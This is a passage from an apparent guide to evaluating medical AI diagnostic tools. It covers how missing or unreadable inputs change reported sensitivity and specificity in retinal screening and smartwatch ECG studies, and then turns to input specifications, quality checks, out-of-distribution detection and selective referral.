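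A broad test set is also needed to discover hidden subgroups. Nobody could have found the weak results for pneumothorax without a chest drain in a cohort where every patient had a drain.

An average over many kinds of patient describes none of them well, so a broad cohort reported with a single overall figure can mislead readers as much as a narrow one. Reporting each group separately takes more cases, labels and work.

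The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because training, testing and the final claim can cover different patients. The eye-screening developers could train on every photograph with a reliable diagnosis, if that helps the model. Their claim should cover only groups with enough cases to support it. Their test set can leave out only patients whom a clinic could identify and send elsewhere before using the model. For example, they can leave out pregnant patients if the clinic asks about pregnancy first, but they should keep a photograph of an undiagnosed inherited disease, even if it is their only example of that disease.

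## Counting images and signals the model cannot read

Even a test set that excludes nobody will contain patients for whom the model gives no answer, because their photographs fail its quality check or the staff could not take one. These patients still either have the disease or do not, and researchers have to decide how to count them. In one recent trial, that decision alone changed a product's sensitivity from 53% to 94%.

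### One trial, three sensitivities

*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial screening products for diabetic retinopathy on 1,716 patients at a diabetes centre in north-eastern Germany. Staff photographed the patients' eyes without using drops to widen the pupils. Within a week, an ophthalmologist widened the pupils with drops and examined each patient's eyes directly. This examination was the reference standard, so even patients without a usable photograph had a diagnosis. It found that 313 patients had more than mild retinopathy, a common threshold for referral to a specialist.

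One of the products, IDx-DR, needs four photographs, two of each eye. It gave no result for 571 patients. Staff could not photograph 98 of them at all and took too few photographs of another 35, and the software rejected the photographs of the other 438 for poor quality. The counts below follow from the percentages that Poschkamp and colleagues published.

| IDx-DR result | Referable disease | No referable disease | Total |
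|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | 165 | 164 | 329 |
| Clear | 18 | 798 | 816 |
| No result | 130 | 441 | 571 |
| Total | 313 | 1,403 | 1,716 |

Researchers commonly count the patients in the "no result" row in one of three ways.

| Treatment of the 571 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 165 of 183 (90.2%) | 798 of 962 (83.0%) |
| Count every missing result as wrong | 165 of 313 (52.7%) | 798 of 1,403 (56.9%) |
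| Refer them all to a specialist | 295 of 313 (94.2%) | 798 of 1,403 (56.9%) |

Excluding patients whose images IDx-DR cannot read shows how often it is right when it gives an answer. Most studies publish this figure, which here is 90.2%, close to the 87.2% from the trial used to bring the product to market.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends the "intention to diagnose" approach, which counts every missing result as wrong. When there is no result, a patient with the disease counts as a missed case and a patient without it counts as a false alarm. This stops developers from improving their figures by rejecting difficult photographs.

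However, no clinic would get this pair of figures, because it counts the 441 people without referable disease as referred and the 130 with it as sent home. A clinic could not treat the two groups differently, because it does not know who is in which. If it sent everyone without a result home, sensitivity would be 52.7% and specificity 88.3%. If it referred them all, sensitivity would be 94.2% and specificity 56.9%.

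The approach also penalises a rejected photograph as heavily as a wrong answer. If the maker of IDx-DR replaced each missing result with a coin toss, sensitivity counted this way would rise from 52.7% and specificity from 56.9%, both to about 73%. But in a clinic that refers everyone without a result, about 65 patients with referable disease would then go home instead of seeing a specialist, and the number of missed patients would rise from 18 to about 83.

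Counting missing results as referrals matches what a careful clinic does, but a product that rejected every photograph would then have a sensitivity of 100%. Only its specificity and the number of referrals would show that it was useless. In the German study, this policy would send 900 of the 1,716 patients to a specialist, including 295 with referable disease. IDx-DR identified 165 of those 295. The other 130 would be referred only because the software had given no result for them, as would 441 people without referable disease.

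### Who had no result

IDx-DR gave no result for 42% of the patients with referable disease (130 of 313) and 31% of those without it (441 of 1,403). Excluding patients with no result therefore removes a larger share of those with referable disease.

Most of this difference arose among patients whom staff could not photograph. Their numbers can be calculated from the published percentages for the other product, RetCAD, which scored every patient who had at least one photograph. Staff could not photograph 98 patients, 46 of whom had referable disease. These 98 included 15% of all patients with referable disease and 4% of the others. Among patients with at least one photograph, IDx-DR gave no result for 31% of those with referable disease (84 of 267) and 29% of those without it (389 of 1,351).

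The results of the software's quality check thus hardly depended on disease, and most of the imbalance arose when staff tried to take the photographs. Of the 134 patients with severe retinopathy, 29 had no photograph. Long-standing diabetes can bring on cataracts earlier and damage the nerves that widen the pupil, which may explain why the sickest eyes were the hardest to photograph.

A hospital's image archive would hold the rejected photographs but nothing from the 98 patients who had none, so a test set built from it would omit the group in which disease was most common.

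### Software that scores every photograph

RetCAD scores the severity of retinopathy in each eye from 0 to 5. It flagged the photographs of 134 eyes as poor and advised referral, but still scored those eyes. An ophthalmologist also graded the same photographs, without the direct examination. The table counts every patient without a result as referred.

| Reader | Coverage | Sensitivity among patients with a result | Sensitivity after referring the rest | Specificity after referring the rest | Referrals |
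|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 66.7% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 56.9% | 900 |
| RetCAD, maker's threshold | 94.3% | 70.4% | 74.8% | 90.4% | 369 |
| RetCAD, lower threshold | 94.3% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 66.5% | 766 |
| Ophthalmologist | 70.9% | 78.2% | 86.6% | 72.6% | 656 |

The ophthalmologist could grade the photographs of only 1,217 patients, so many of the photographs really were poor, and IDx-DR was probably not much too strict about image quality.

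At the maker's threshold, RetCAD returns a result for almost every patient but misses about 30% of the referable disease in the photographs. Poschkamp and colleagues then lowered the referral threshold to 0.1. At that setting, RetCAD refers slightly more patients with referable disease than IDx-DR does, with 134 fewer referrals overall. This is promising, but the researchers chose the threshold on the same patients they used to test it. RetCAD's maker also supplied the analyses free of charge.

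High coverage is valuable only if the extra answers are better than guesses. The most useful figure for a buyer would be RetCAD's sensitivity among the 438 patients whose photographs IDx-DR rejected.

Comparing the two products' sensitivities among patients with a result is misleading, because the 90.2% comes from 1,145 patients and the 70.4% from 1,618. Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, avoided this problem by comparing IDx-DR and RetCAD on 758 Polish patients whose photographs both products accepted. They excluded 107 patients for poor image quality, 84 of them because of IDx-DR's quality check.

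That compares the products on the same patients, but it gives RetCAD no credit for any of the 84 it could have graded correctly. Grzybowski and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fairly compare how the products handle poor photographs, because the images came from a screening programme that kept only patients who had completed screening with IDx-DR.

### Poor photographs that the software accepts

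A product can also reach full coverage because its quality check fails. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested the software RetinaLyze in ten Danish general practices. The software should return a grey result when a photograph is too poor to analyse, but it never did. Two experienced assessors later checked the photographs, and the researchers classed 62 of the 336 as ungradable, including those on which the assessors disagreed.

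| Photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All 336 | 14 of 19 (73.7%) | 286 of 317 (90.2%) |
| The 274 gradable ones | 12 of 15 (80.0%) | 230 of 259 (88.8%) |
| The 62 ungradable ones | 2 of 4 | 56 of 58 (96.6%) |
| All 336, with the 62 counted as referrals | 16 of 19 (84.2%) | 230 of 317 (72.6%) |

The rise from 73.7% to 80.0% depends on four eyes, of which the software flagged two and missed two. The 95% confidence interval for the 80.0% is 52% to 96%, so the study cannot show how much poor photographs lower sensitivity.

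RetinaLyze counts red spots on the retina, and a blurred photograph shows fewer of them. The software cleared 58 of the 62 ungradable photographs (94%), compared with 233 of the 274 gradable ones (85%). A poor photograph may therefore tend to produce a reassuring result, when rejecting it would have prompted staff to try again.

Krogh and colleagues taught the staff to check the photographs themselves but also told them that the software would detect poor ones, and a few staff members relied on it entirely. The camera showed each photograph for only two seconds unless someone reopened it.

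The study also excluded people over 70, partly because their eyes can be harder to photograph. A practice that used the same software to screen all its patients would therefore probably get a higher proportion of poor photographs than the study's 18%.

An Australian study, *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Scheetz, Koca and colleagues, 2021), found a similar weakness in different software, tested on 236 patients. Human graders could not diagnose 33 of them because photographs were missing or unreadable, mostly due to small pupils or cataracts. The software cleared seven of the 33.

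Unlike the German researchers, Scheetz and colleagues used human grading of the photographs as the reference standard, so an unreadable photograph also left the patient without a diagnosis. They reported a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 87.7% without the 33 excluded patients. They calculated that sensitivity would fall to 85.9% if all 33 had referable disease, and specificity would fall to 76.1% if none did. The excluded patients were older than the others and had had diabetes for longer, so some of them probably had the disease.

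### Coverage in the makers' own trials

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, to authorise IDx-DR. The maker of IDx-DR paid for the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. The accuracy analysis included 819 of them. Of the other 81, eight had not completed the procedures, 40 had no complete reference grading, and 33 had photographs that IDx-DR rejected.

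The share of patients with a result depends on which patients are counted. It is 91% of the 900 who enrolled, 92% of the 892 who completed the procedures, and 96.1% of the 852 who had a reference grading. The last figure, called "imageability" in the trial, is the fairest measure of the software alone, but it leaves out patients whose reference photographs were unusable, some of whom may also have been hard for the clinic's staff to photograph.

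Coverage also depends on how hard the staff try to get a readable photograph. In the American trial, they could make three attempts, then had to use drops to widen the pupils before making up to three more. About 24% of participants needed the drops before IDx-DR gave a result. The German staff used no drops, and IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 25.5% of all patients. The two groups differed in other ways, but the similar percentages suggest that drops would have made many of the German photographs readable. Coverage of 96% or 67% therefore measures the whole procedure, including the drops, the camera and the staff.

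The way of counting people without a software result matters much less in the American trial, where there were only 33 of them. Ten of the 33 had referable disease. The simple sensitivity among the 819 was 87.4% (173 of 198), which becomes 83.2% if the ten count as missed and 88.0% if they count as referred. The 83.2% is below the trial's stated goal of 85%, though it would probably still have passed the formal test, which only had to rule out 75%. Abràmoff and colleagues published a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7% that accounts for the 40 people without a reference grading but not for the 33.

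Of the 73 people who completed the procedures but could not be included in the analysis, 48% had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the other 819. The paper reports no significant difference in race, yet 47% of the 73 were Black, compared with 28% of the others. Comparing those two percentages directly gives a p-value of about 0.001. Some of the 73 lacked a reference grading rather than a software result, so the software did not necessarily cause the gap, but the gap deserved further analysis.

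The maker's later product works with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph of each eye. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024), the software gave a result for 95.8% of patients but only 90.6% of eyes. The 567 patients in the analysis contributed 1,073 eyes, so 61 patients had only one eye included. A patient can therefore count as covered with only one eye assessed.

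The trial also includes a preplanned worst-case analysis that counts every unreadable eye as wrong. Sensitivity for individual eyes falls from 79.6% to 64.5%, but unreadable photographs account for less than half of the drop. The worst-case analysis counted 220 of 341 diseased eyes as correctly detected. Of those 341 eyes, 311 were readable, so the unadjusted sensitivity among readable eyes was 220 of 311, or 70.7%. The rest of the drop arises because the 79.6% came from a resampling method that increased the share of severe cases to match the target population.

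Abràmoff and colleagues also combine coverage and accuracy in one measure:

population achieved sensitivity ≈ sensitivity × access × diagnosability

Access is the share of the population that the product reaches, and diagnosability is coverage among those people. Sensitivity times diagnosability is 87.2% × 96.1%, or 83.8%, for the desktop system and 81.5% × 95.8%, or 78.1%, for the handheld one. The handheld system would find as many patients as the desktop one if it reached 7% more people, which seems plausible for a cheaper camera.

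Multiplying sensitivity by coverage is useful for comparing two products with similar coverage, but it assumes that patients with the disease are as likely to get a result as everyone else. In the German study, this gives 90.2% × 66.7%, or 60.2%, but IDx-DR identified 52.7% of the patients with referable disease.

### Inconclusive heart recordings

The same choice affects models that read signals. Some smartwatches can record a 30-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and check it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The FDA's 2018 decision on Apple's ECG app, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, describes a trial in which cardiologists read a standard ECG taken at the same time as the app's recording. The decision's table leaves out 46 people whose app result the researchers did not report, mostly because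 of technical problems in the study. It also leaves out a few people with other rhythms or an unreadable standard ECG.

| App's result | Atrial fibrillation | Normal rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 236 | 1 |
| Normal rhythm | 4 | 238 |
| Unclassified | 7 | 6 |
| Unreadable | 30 | 18 |
| Total | 277 | 263 |

Among recordings that the app classified, sensitivity was 98.3% (236 of 240) and specificity was 99.6% (238 of 239). Across all recordings in the table, the app identified 85.2% of the people with atrial fibrillation and 90.5% of those with a normal rhythm. Apple's goals were 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity, and the protocol applied them only to classified recordings. The app would have missed both goals if they had applied to every recording in the table.

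The 85.2% is a harsh figure for a watch, because its owner can make another recording a minute later. A second attempt will often work if the first failed because the person moved their arm, but not if atrial fibrillation keeps their heart rate above 120 beats per minute, because the 2018 app did not classify recordings at such rates.

*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (2023), a review of statistical methods, distinguishes valid inconclusive results from invalid ones. It cites a proposal to show the valid ones next to the positive and negative results, split by whether the patient has the disease, and the invalid ones in a separate table. In Apple's trial, "unclassified" would be a valid inconclusive result and "unreadable" an invalid one.

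An inconclusive result can be a warning sign of disease. *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* (2026) reports on 1,093 watch recordings from 52 patients after a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation. The watch labelled 342 of the recordings (31.3%) as neither atrial fibrillation nor normal. Experts found atrial fibrillation in 68 (57.1%) of the 119 labelled "high heart rate", so an analysis that excluded those 119 would lose a group of mostly positive recordings. The 31.3% probably overstates how often the watch fails to classify a recording, since patients were more likely to send in abnormal or inconclusive recordings than normal ones.

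Doctors can read some of the recordings that the software cannot. In Apple's trial, the app gave no classification for 12% of the recordings it analysed, while cardiologists who read the app's recordings found about 7% unreadable. Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, pooled 18 studies and found that doctors had difficulty reading only 3% of smartwatch recordings. A service that passes inconclusive recordings to a cardiologist should therefore report the combined accuracy of the app and the cardiologist, and how many recordings the cardiologist had to read.

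Published figures do not always allow this kind of recalculation. A review, *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* (2025), describes a study of another watch, the Withings ScanWatch, in 262 people. Sensitivity was 77.0% with all recordings included and 96.3% when those the algorithm labelled "noise" or "other" were excluded.

The FDA cleared a Withings ECG app in 2025. The FDA (2025) summary gives a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 99.8% "in classifiable recordings", but not the share of recordings that were unclassifiable. The app may have improved since the earlier study, but a buyer cannot tell from the summary how often it will return a result. The 2018 decision on Apple's app gave the full counts.

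### Matching the figure to the question

Each way of counting answers a different question, as the results for IDx-DR in the German study show.

| Question | Figure | IDx-DR in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the model right when it gives an answer? | Sensitivity and specificity among patients with a result | 90.2% and 83.0% |
| How many patients get an answer? | Coverage | 66.7% |
| Are patients with the disease less likely to get one? | Coverage with and without the disease | 58% and 69% |
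| How many patients with the disease does the model itself identify? | Sensitivity with missing results counted as missed | 52.7% |
| How many patients with the disease reach a specialist? | Sensitivity with missing results counted as referrals | 94.2% |
| How many patients do the specialists have to see? | Referrals, including patients without a result | 900 of 1,716 |
| How safe is it to send home a patient whom the model cleared? | Share of cleared patients without the disease | 798 of 816 (97.8%) |

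A hospital deciding whether to buy IDx-DR mainly needs the last three rows, which show what would happen to its patients and specialists. Engineers working to improve the model need the first row, and a manager deciding whether to pay for better cameras or allow eye drops needs the coverage figures.

Because the choice makes such a large difference, researchers should make it before they see any results. A trial's protocol should settle the following points.

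1. **Who is in the denominator.** It should include everyone who came for the test, including people whom staff could not photograph or record.
2. **How many attempts staff may make and whether they may use drops.** The rules should match what clinics will do. If clinics will not use drops, the coverage from a trial that used them will be too high.
3. **What counts as no result.** The protocol should say how to treat a patient with one readable eye, or a clear heart recording that the app does not classify.
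4. **What happens to patients without a result.** The main analysis should follow the same rule. Scheetz and colleagues decided in advance to count photographs that their software could not grade as positive, because Australian guidelines say to refer patients when staff cannot see the back of the eye. If no such rule exists, counting missing results as errors is a cautious default. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* (2026) does this in its main analysis of ChatGPT's answers about 300 masses, and leaves the inconclusive answers out only in a secondary one.
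5. **How patients without a usable image will get a diagnosis.** A direct examination, as in the German study, works for everyone. If the diagnosis has to come from the same photograph, the researchers should plan to report the best and worst cases.
6. **Which patients the performance goals apply to.** A goal for sensitivity among classified recordings needs a minimum coverage beside it, or a product can meet the goal by rejecting more recordings.

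Published studies should then report the numbers of positive, negative and missing results separately for patients with and without the disease. Those six numbers are enough to calculate every figure in the table above.

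## Specifying valid inputs and checking them in use

Developers write an input specification that states which patients, devices, formats, units and ranges the model accepts. Whether a patient gets a result depends on these limits. Software can enforce part of the specification, and clinic staff have to enforce the rest.

### Two sample specifications

The table gives invented specifications for the eye-screening model and for the ward model that estimates, 24 hours after admission, a patient's risk of needing intensive care.

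| | Eye-screening model | Ward model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Aged 18 to 80 with diagnosed diabetes, no earlier laser treatment, not pregnant | Aged 18 or over, on a general ward 24 hours after admission, not receiving comfort care only |
| Devices | Camera models A and B | The hospital's own monitors and laboratory |
| View | One colour photograph of each eye, 45° wide, centred on the macula (the centre of the retina) | Does not apply |
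| File format | DICOM, at least 1,500 by 1,500 pixels, with the camera model and the eye (left or right) recorded | FHIR messages, each with a test code, value, unit and time of measurement |
| Units | HbA1c in % or mmol/mol, always stated | Glucose in mg/dL or mmol/L, always stated |
| Permitted ranges | HbA1c from 2.5% to 25% (4 to 250 mmol/mol) | Limits of physiological possibility, such as a heart rate of 0 to 300 |
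| Required fields | Both photographs, age | Age, admission time, heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation |
| Maximum age of a result | Photographs from the same day; HbA1c from the past six months | Vital signs from the past four hours; blood tests from the past 24 |
| Required field absent | Staff take the photograph again or, if they cannot, refer the patient | No score; the software names the missing measurement and prompts a nurse to take it |
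| Optional field absent | No HbA1c: a second model that does not use it | No blood test: the formula for filling gaps that the developers used in testing |

DICOM is the standard file format for medical images and stores details of the patient and the camera with the picture. FHIR is a standard for exchanging health records.

Most lines in the table repeat a choice that the developers made when they built the cohort. The eye-screening model has an upper age limit of 80 and rejects images from the older camera because its test set had the same limits. Developers who want a wider specification have to test the model on the patients or cameras they want to add.

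The software can read the camera model from the file and calculate the patient's age, but somebody has to enter whether the patient is pregnant. Each line of the specification therefore needs a program or a person responsible for checking it.

A two-year-old HbA1c result is a poor guide to a patient's present blood sugar, but a strict limit on the age of results would exclude people who rarely see a doctor. Using the second model for these patients keeps them in the service.

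### Format and metadata

The software first compares the file with the specification: the format, the number of photographs, the camera, the field of view, the patient's age and the unit of each result. This check needs no machine learning, and it should come first because the later ones may be unreliable on the wrong type of input. For example, a quality check developed on 45° photographs might reject a sharp photograph that shows most of the retina.

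In *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, Karabeg, Petrovski and colleagues (2025) tested the EyeArt screening software in Oslo. EyeArt needs two 45° photographs of each eye. They excluded 25 of the 153 patients who agreed to take part because the university hospital had photographed them with an Optos wide-field camera, whose images EyeArt could not analyse. A clinic with only that camera would get no results from EyeArt, however good its photographs were.

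The hospital's other camera took photographs 133° wide, which the researchers cropped to about 45° so that EyeArt would accept them. Cropping met the format requirement but kept the colours, lighting and sharpness of a camera that nobody had validated with the software. Karabeg and colleagues suggest that this may explain the modest specificity of 83% for referable disease. They also point out that the FDA requires specific camera models for EyeArt, while European rules allow any retinal camera, so the same photograph can be a valid input in Norway but not in the United States.

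EyeArt also expects photographs of both eyes. If the photographs of one eye were unreadable, it reported both eyes as ungradable, so the researchers uploaded the readable eye's photographs twice. This worked, which suggests that the software does not check whether the two sets are identical. In a clinic, the same workaround could put a result in the record for an eye that nobody had examined. The specification should state what staff should do when a patient has readable photographs of only one eye.

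### Image and signal quality

A quality check is itself a classifier, so it can accept an unreadable image or reject a readable one. Developers can measure both error rates by comparing its decisions with those of human graders. Two studies allow this comparison. Silvestrini, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Retinal Imaging Camera With On-Device Intelligence for Primary Care*, tested the check built into a camera made by their employer, Verily. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested commercial screening software at a health centre in the Indian state of Punjab.

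| | Verily camera | Indian study |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 343 images | 686 eyes |
| Unreadable according to graders | 21 | 50 |
| Unreadable and rejected by the check | 20 (95%) | 4 (8%) |
| Readable according to graders | 322 | 636 |
| Readable and accepted by the check | 292 (91%) | 636 (100%) |

Duggal and colleagues treat "gradable" as the positive result, so they report 100% sensitivity and 8% specificity. The check agreed with the graders on 93% of eyes, the same as a check that accepted everything. They report a kappa of 0.69 for image quality, but the counts in the table give about 0.14.

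Of the 50 eyes that the Indian software should have rejected, 21 had a cataract, but none of the four it did reject had one. Duggal and colleagues report a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for retinopathy, and suggest that cataracts lowered the specificity by causing false alarms. But the software found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the graders in 189, so its sensitivity cannot have been above 66%. The reported sensitivity and specificity appear to be swapped, and the software's main problem was that it missed disease.

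The Verily check makes the opposite kind of error, since graders could read 30 of the 50 images it rejected. These errors do little harm because the patient is still at the camera and another photograph takes seconds. If the check ran overnight on a server, each rejection would mean another appointment, and a looser threshold might be better. The one unreadable image it accepted was clear but badly framed. The check measures darkness, overexposure, blur and haze, so a separate check would have to confirm that the right part of the retina is in view.

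Some products have no quality check, whereas the Danish screening software had a "poor image" result but never returned it. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) evaluated DAIRET in an Italian diabetes clinic. DAIRET has only two outputs, "suspected" and "not suspected", and the staff did not screen photographs for quality or retake them. DAIRET labelled most of the poor photographs "suspected".

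Classifying a blurred photograph as "suspected" is a fairly safe default, because "suspected" patients go to an eye specialist. But the doctor cannot tell whether the software detected bleeding or received a blurred image, and so has no reason to order another photograph. The software classified 271 of 1,051 patients as suspected, and 25 of those had referable disease.

DAIRET flagged every patient in whom the ophthalmologist found referable disease. However, the ophthalmologist graded the same photographs, all taken without eye drops, and, like DAIRET, rejected none. In the German study of IDx-DR and RetCAD, also without drops, an ophthalmologist could grade the photographs of only 71% of patients. The German patients had more advanced disease, but rejecting no photographs from 1,051 people suggests that the Italian ophthalmologist graded whatever was visible. If a cataract hid the damage,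 both DAIRET and the ophthalmologist would have called the patient healthy, and the study would have counted that as a correct answer. The maker also does not document how the software combines four photographs into one result, so a clinic cannot work out how much one bad photograph matters.

Hospital records need quality checks too. An oxygen sensor that has slipped off a finger can report a low but possible value, which a range limit would accept. The software can look for a weak pulse signal, or a sudden drop in oxygen with no change in heart rate, and prompt a nurse to measure again if it finds either.

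### Similarity to the development data

A retinal photograph can be sharp and in the right format but still show something absent from the development data, such as the pale retina of a person with albinism. Methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs score how unfamiliar each input is and reject those beyond a threshold. Most base the score on the model's confidence, the input's distance from the development data, or the error in reconstructing the input.

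A confidence score comes from the model's own answer. A classifier gives each diagnosis k a number z and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ (sum of exp(z) over all diagnoses)

The score is the largest probability the model gives to any diagnosis, and a low score marks the input as unfamiliar. The score can miss an unknown disease because the probabilities always add up to 1 across the diagnoses the model can predict, and one of those may get nearly all of the probability.

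Distance methods use an earlier stage of the calculation. Before a neural network chooses a diagnosis, it turns the image into a list of numbers called features. Developers record the average features μ of the training images for each diagnosis, and the matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. For a new image with features f, the Mahalanobis distance d is given by:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

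If the features are uncorrelated, this is the ordinary distance with each feature measured in standard deviations. Suppose two features both average 10, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. An image that scores 13 on both is 3 standard deviations from the average on the first and 0.6 on the second, so its distance is √(9 + 0.36), or about 3.1. The detector uses the distance to the nearest diagnosis, and another version uses the distance to the most similar training images.

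Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. The network is trained only on the development data, so it should rebuild familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the size of the difference between the input and its reconstruction. *MaRS* (2026) adjusts this score for how much each part of the difference normally varies, so a small error counts for more where the network is usually accurate. A tiny unfamiliar lesion may still add very little to the score.

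*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs on three tasks: recognising dividing cells under a microscope, identifying instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. The table shows how well some of the methods detected "near" unfamiliar inputs, which resemble the development data, averaged over the three tasks. Examples of near inputs are cells from another type of tumour and a stroke patient's brain scan.

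| Method | What it measures | AUROC | Unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Largest probability | 0.53 | 92% |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to similar training images | 0.72 | 63% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance to the nearest diagnosis, last layer of features | 0.79 | 51% |
| Residual | What remains after removing the main patterns in the features, a simple form of reconstruction error | 0.80 | 50% |
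| ViM | Residual and confidence combined | 0.81 | 49% |
| Mahalanobis ensemble | Distance at every layer of the network | 0.96 | 12% |

The surgical model's confidence was barely better than chance for distinguishing familiar images from unfamiliar ones. It averaged 79% when the model labelled a familiar image as a grasper and 94% when the model gave the same label to robotic instruments from operations on pigs.

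Even a moderately accurate detector produces many false rejections, because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs are unfamiliar. Using the Mahalanobis figures in the table, the check would reject 49 of these and 495 ordinary photographs, so about nine in ten rejections would be mistakes. It would also accept the other 51 unfamiliar photographs.

Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the ensemble's 0.96 may mislead. The method uses the network's early layers, which respond to colours and edges, so it is very good at detecting a different scanner. It separated cells almost perfectly when the species, scanner and hospital had all changed, but did much worse on a different human tumour from the same scanner and hospital. The second case is more worrying for a clinic, which will use its usual camera on a patient with an undiagnosed rare disease. The ensemble also needs examples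 of unfamiliar images to set its weights, and developers cannot collect examples of everything that might arrive.

Eye images give similar results. *PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) used a model that matches images to written descriptions, with healthy eyes and diabetic retinopathy as the familiar categories.

| Unfamiliar images | Confidence score (AUROC) | PROTON (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
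| Glaucoma and macular degeneration | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Wide-field photographs | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Everyday photographs, not medical | 0.76 | 0.85 |

PROTON combines confidence with distance from recent images that the model classified confidently. The confidence score fails on wide-field photographs because they show the same diseases as ordinary ones, so the model confidently matches them to a familiar category. Distance methods that use labelled development images reached 0.69 and 0.71 on these photographs, and adding layers of detailed written descriptions raised the confidence method to 0.88. But for the patients whom the Oslo researchers had to exclude, reading the camera's name in the file would have been more reliable than any of these methods. Detectors are more useful for finding what the file does not record, such as another eye disease, but both scores in the table are poor on that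 task.

Results also depend heavily on the benchmark. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for a new method on MedMNIST, a collection of small standardised medical images. The ReAct method scored 0.87 on MedMNIST but averaged 0.59 in the tests by Gutbrod and colleagues. *CLASP* (2026) found that using more of the network's layers helped with microscope images, but using fewer worked better for chest X-rays. A developer should therefore test a detector on the unfamiliar inputs that the clinic is likely to produce, including other diseases photographed with the usual camera.

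A model can still give correct answers on unfamiliar inputs. For example, it may work well on photographs from a new camera even if the detector rejects all of them. Before blocking the camera permanently, the developers can test the model on a few hundred of these photographs and, if it performs well, add the camera to the specification.

### The model's own uncertainty

Even when a photograph is readable and resembles the training images, the referral decision can be uncertain. If the clinic refers patients above a 10% probability, the decision is much less certain for a patient at 11% than for one at 80%. The simplest rule is to withhold the model's answer when the probability is close to the threshold.

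Developers can also train several copies of the model from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. A common measure, mutual information, is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the separate predictions. If two copies both give a 50% probability of disease, the predictions are uncertain but identical, so mutual information is zero. If one gives 5% and the other 95%, the average is again 50%, but mutual information is 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first pattern suggests an ambiguous image, and the second suggests that the development data were not enough to determine the answer.

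Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, 2026) used five copies of a model to decide which thyroid nodules need a biopsy. Images went to a radiologist if the copies disagreed or the probability was intermediate. On the development dataset, 31% of images went to the radiologist, and the model classified only 14 of 3,574 cancers as not needing a biopsy.

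The researchers then applied the same thresholds to images from another dataset, which sent 84% of them to the radiologist. Referring so many was reasonable, because AUROC had fallen from 0.94 to 0.79 and the probabilities were badly calibrated. But a hospital that had staffed for 31 reviews in every 100 images could not have kept up. Simpler measures, including the largest probability, ranked the model's errors better than mutual information did, so developers should compare a few before adopting a complicated one.

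### When passing patients on makes matters worse

Coverage alone does not show how often a model's answers are right. Selective risk is the error rate among the patients who get an answer:

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ answers given

*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes the usual graph, the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate against coverage as the threshold changes. The curve normally falls as the model answers fewer patients, so it can make withholding answers look free. A clinic also has to count the errors of whatever replaces the model:

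total error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × fallback error

Suppose a model makes predictions for 1,000 patients and is wrong about 50 of them, or 5%. With a rejection rule, it makes predictions for only 800 and is wrong about 24, or 3%. The other 200 go to a doctor, who is wrong about 20, or 10%. The total falls to 44 errors, or 4.4%, even though the doctor's error rate is twice the model's original rate.

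It helps because the rule selected the patients the model was most likely to get wrong. The model would have been wrong about 26 of those 200 patients, or 13%, so any fallback with an error rate below 13% on them is an improvement.

| Situation | Errors among the 800 | Errors among the 200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers everyone | 24 | 26 | 50 (5.0%) |
| Fallback is wrong 10% of the time | 24 | 20 | 44 (4.4%) |
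| Fallback is wrong 15% of the time | 24 | 30 | 54 (5.4%) |
| Rule selects 200 patients at random; fallback is wrong 10% of the time | 40 | 20 | 60 (6.0%) |

The last two rows show the two ways rejection does harm. The fallback may be worse than the model on the patients it receives, or the rule may fail to find the model's errors. A clinic using a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.53 would be close to the bottom row.

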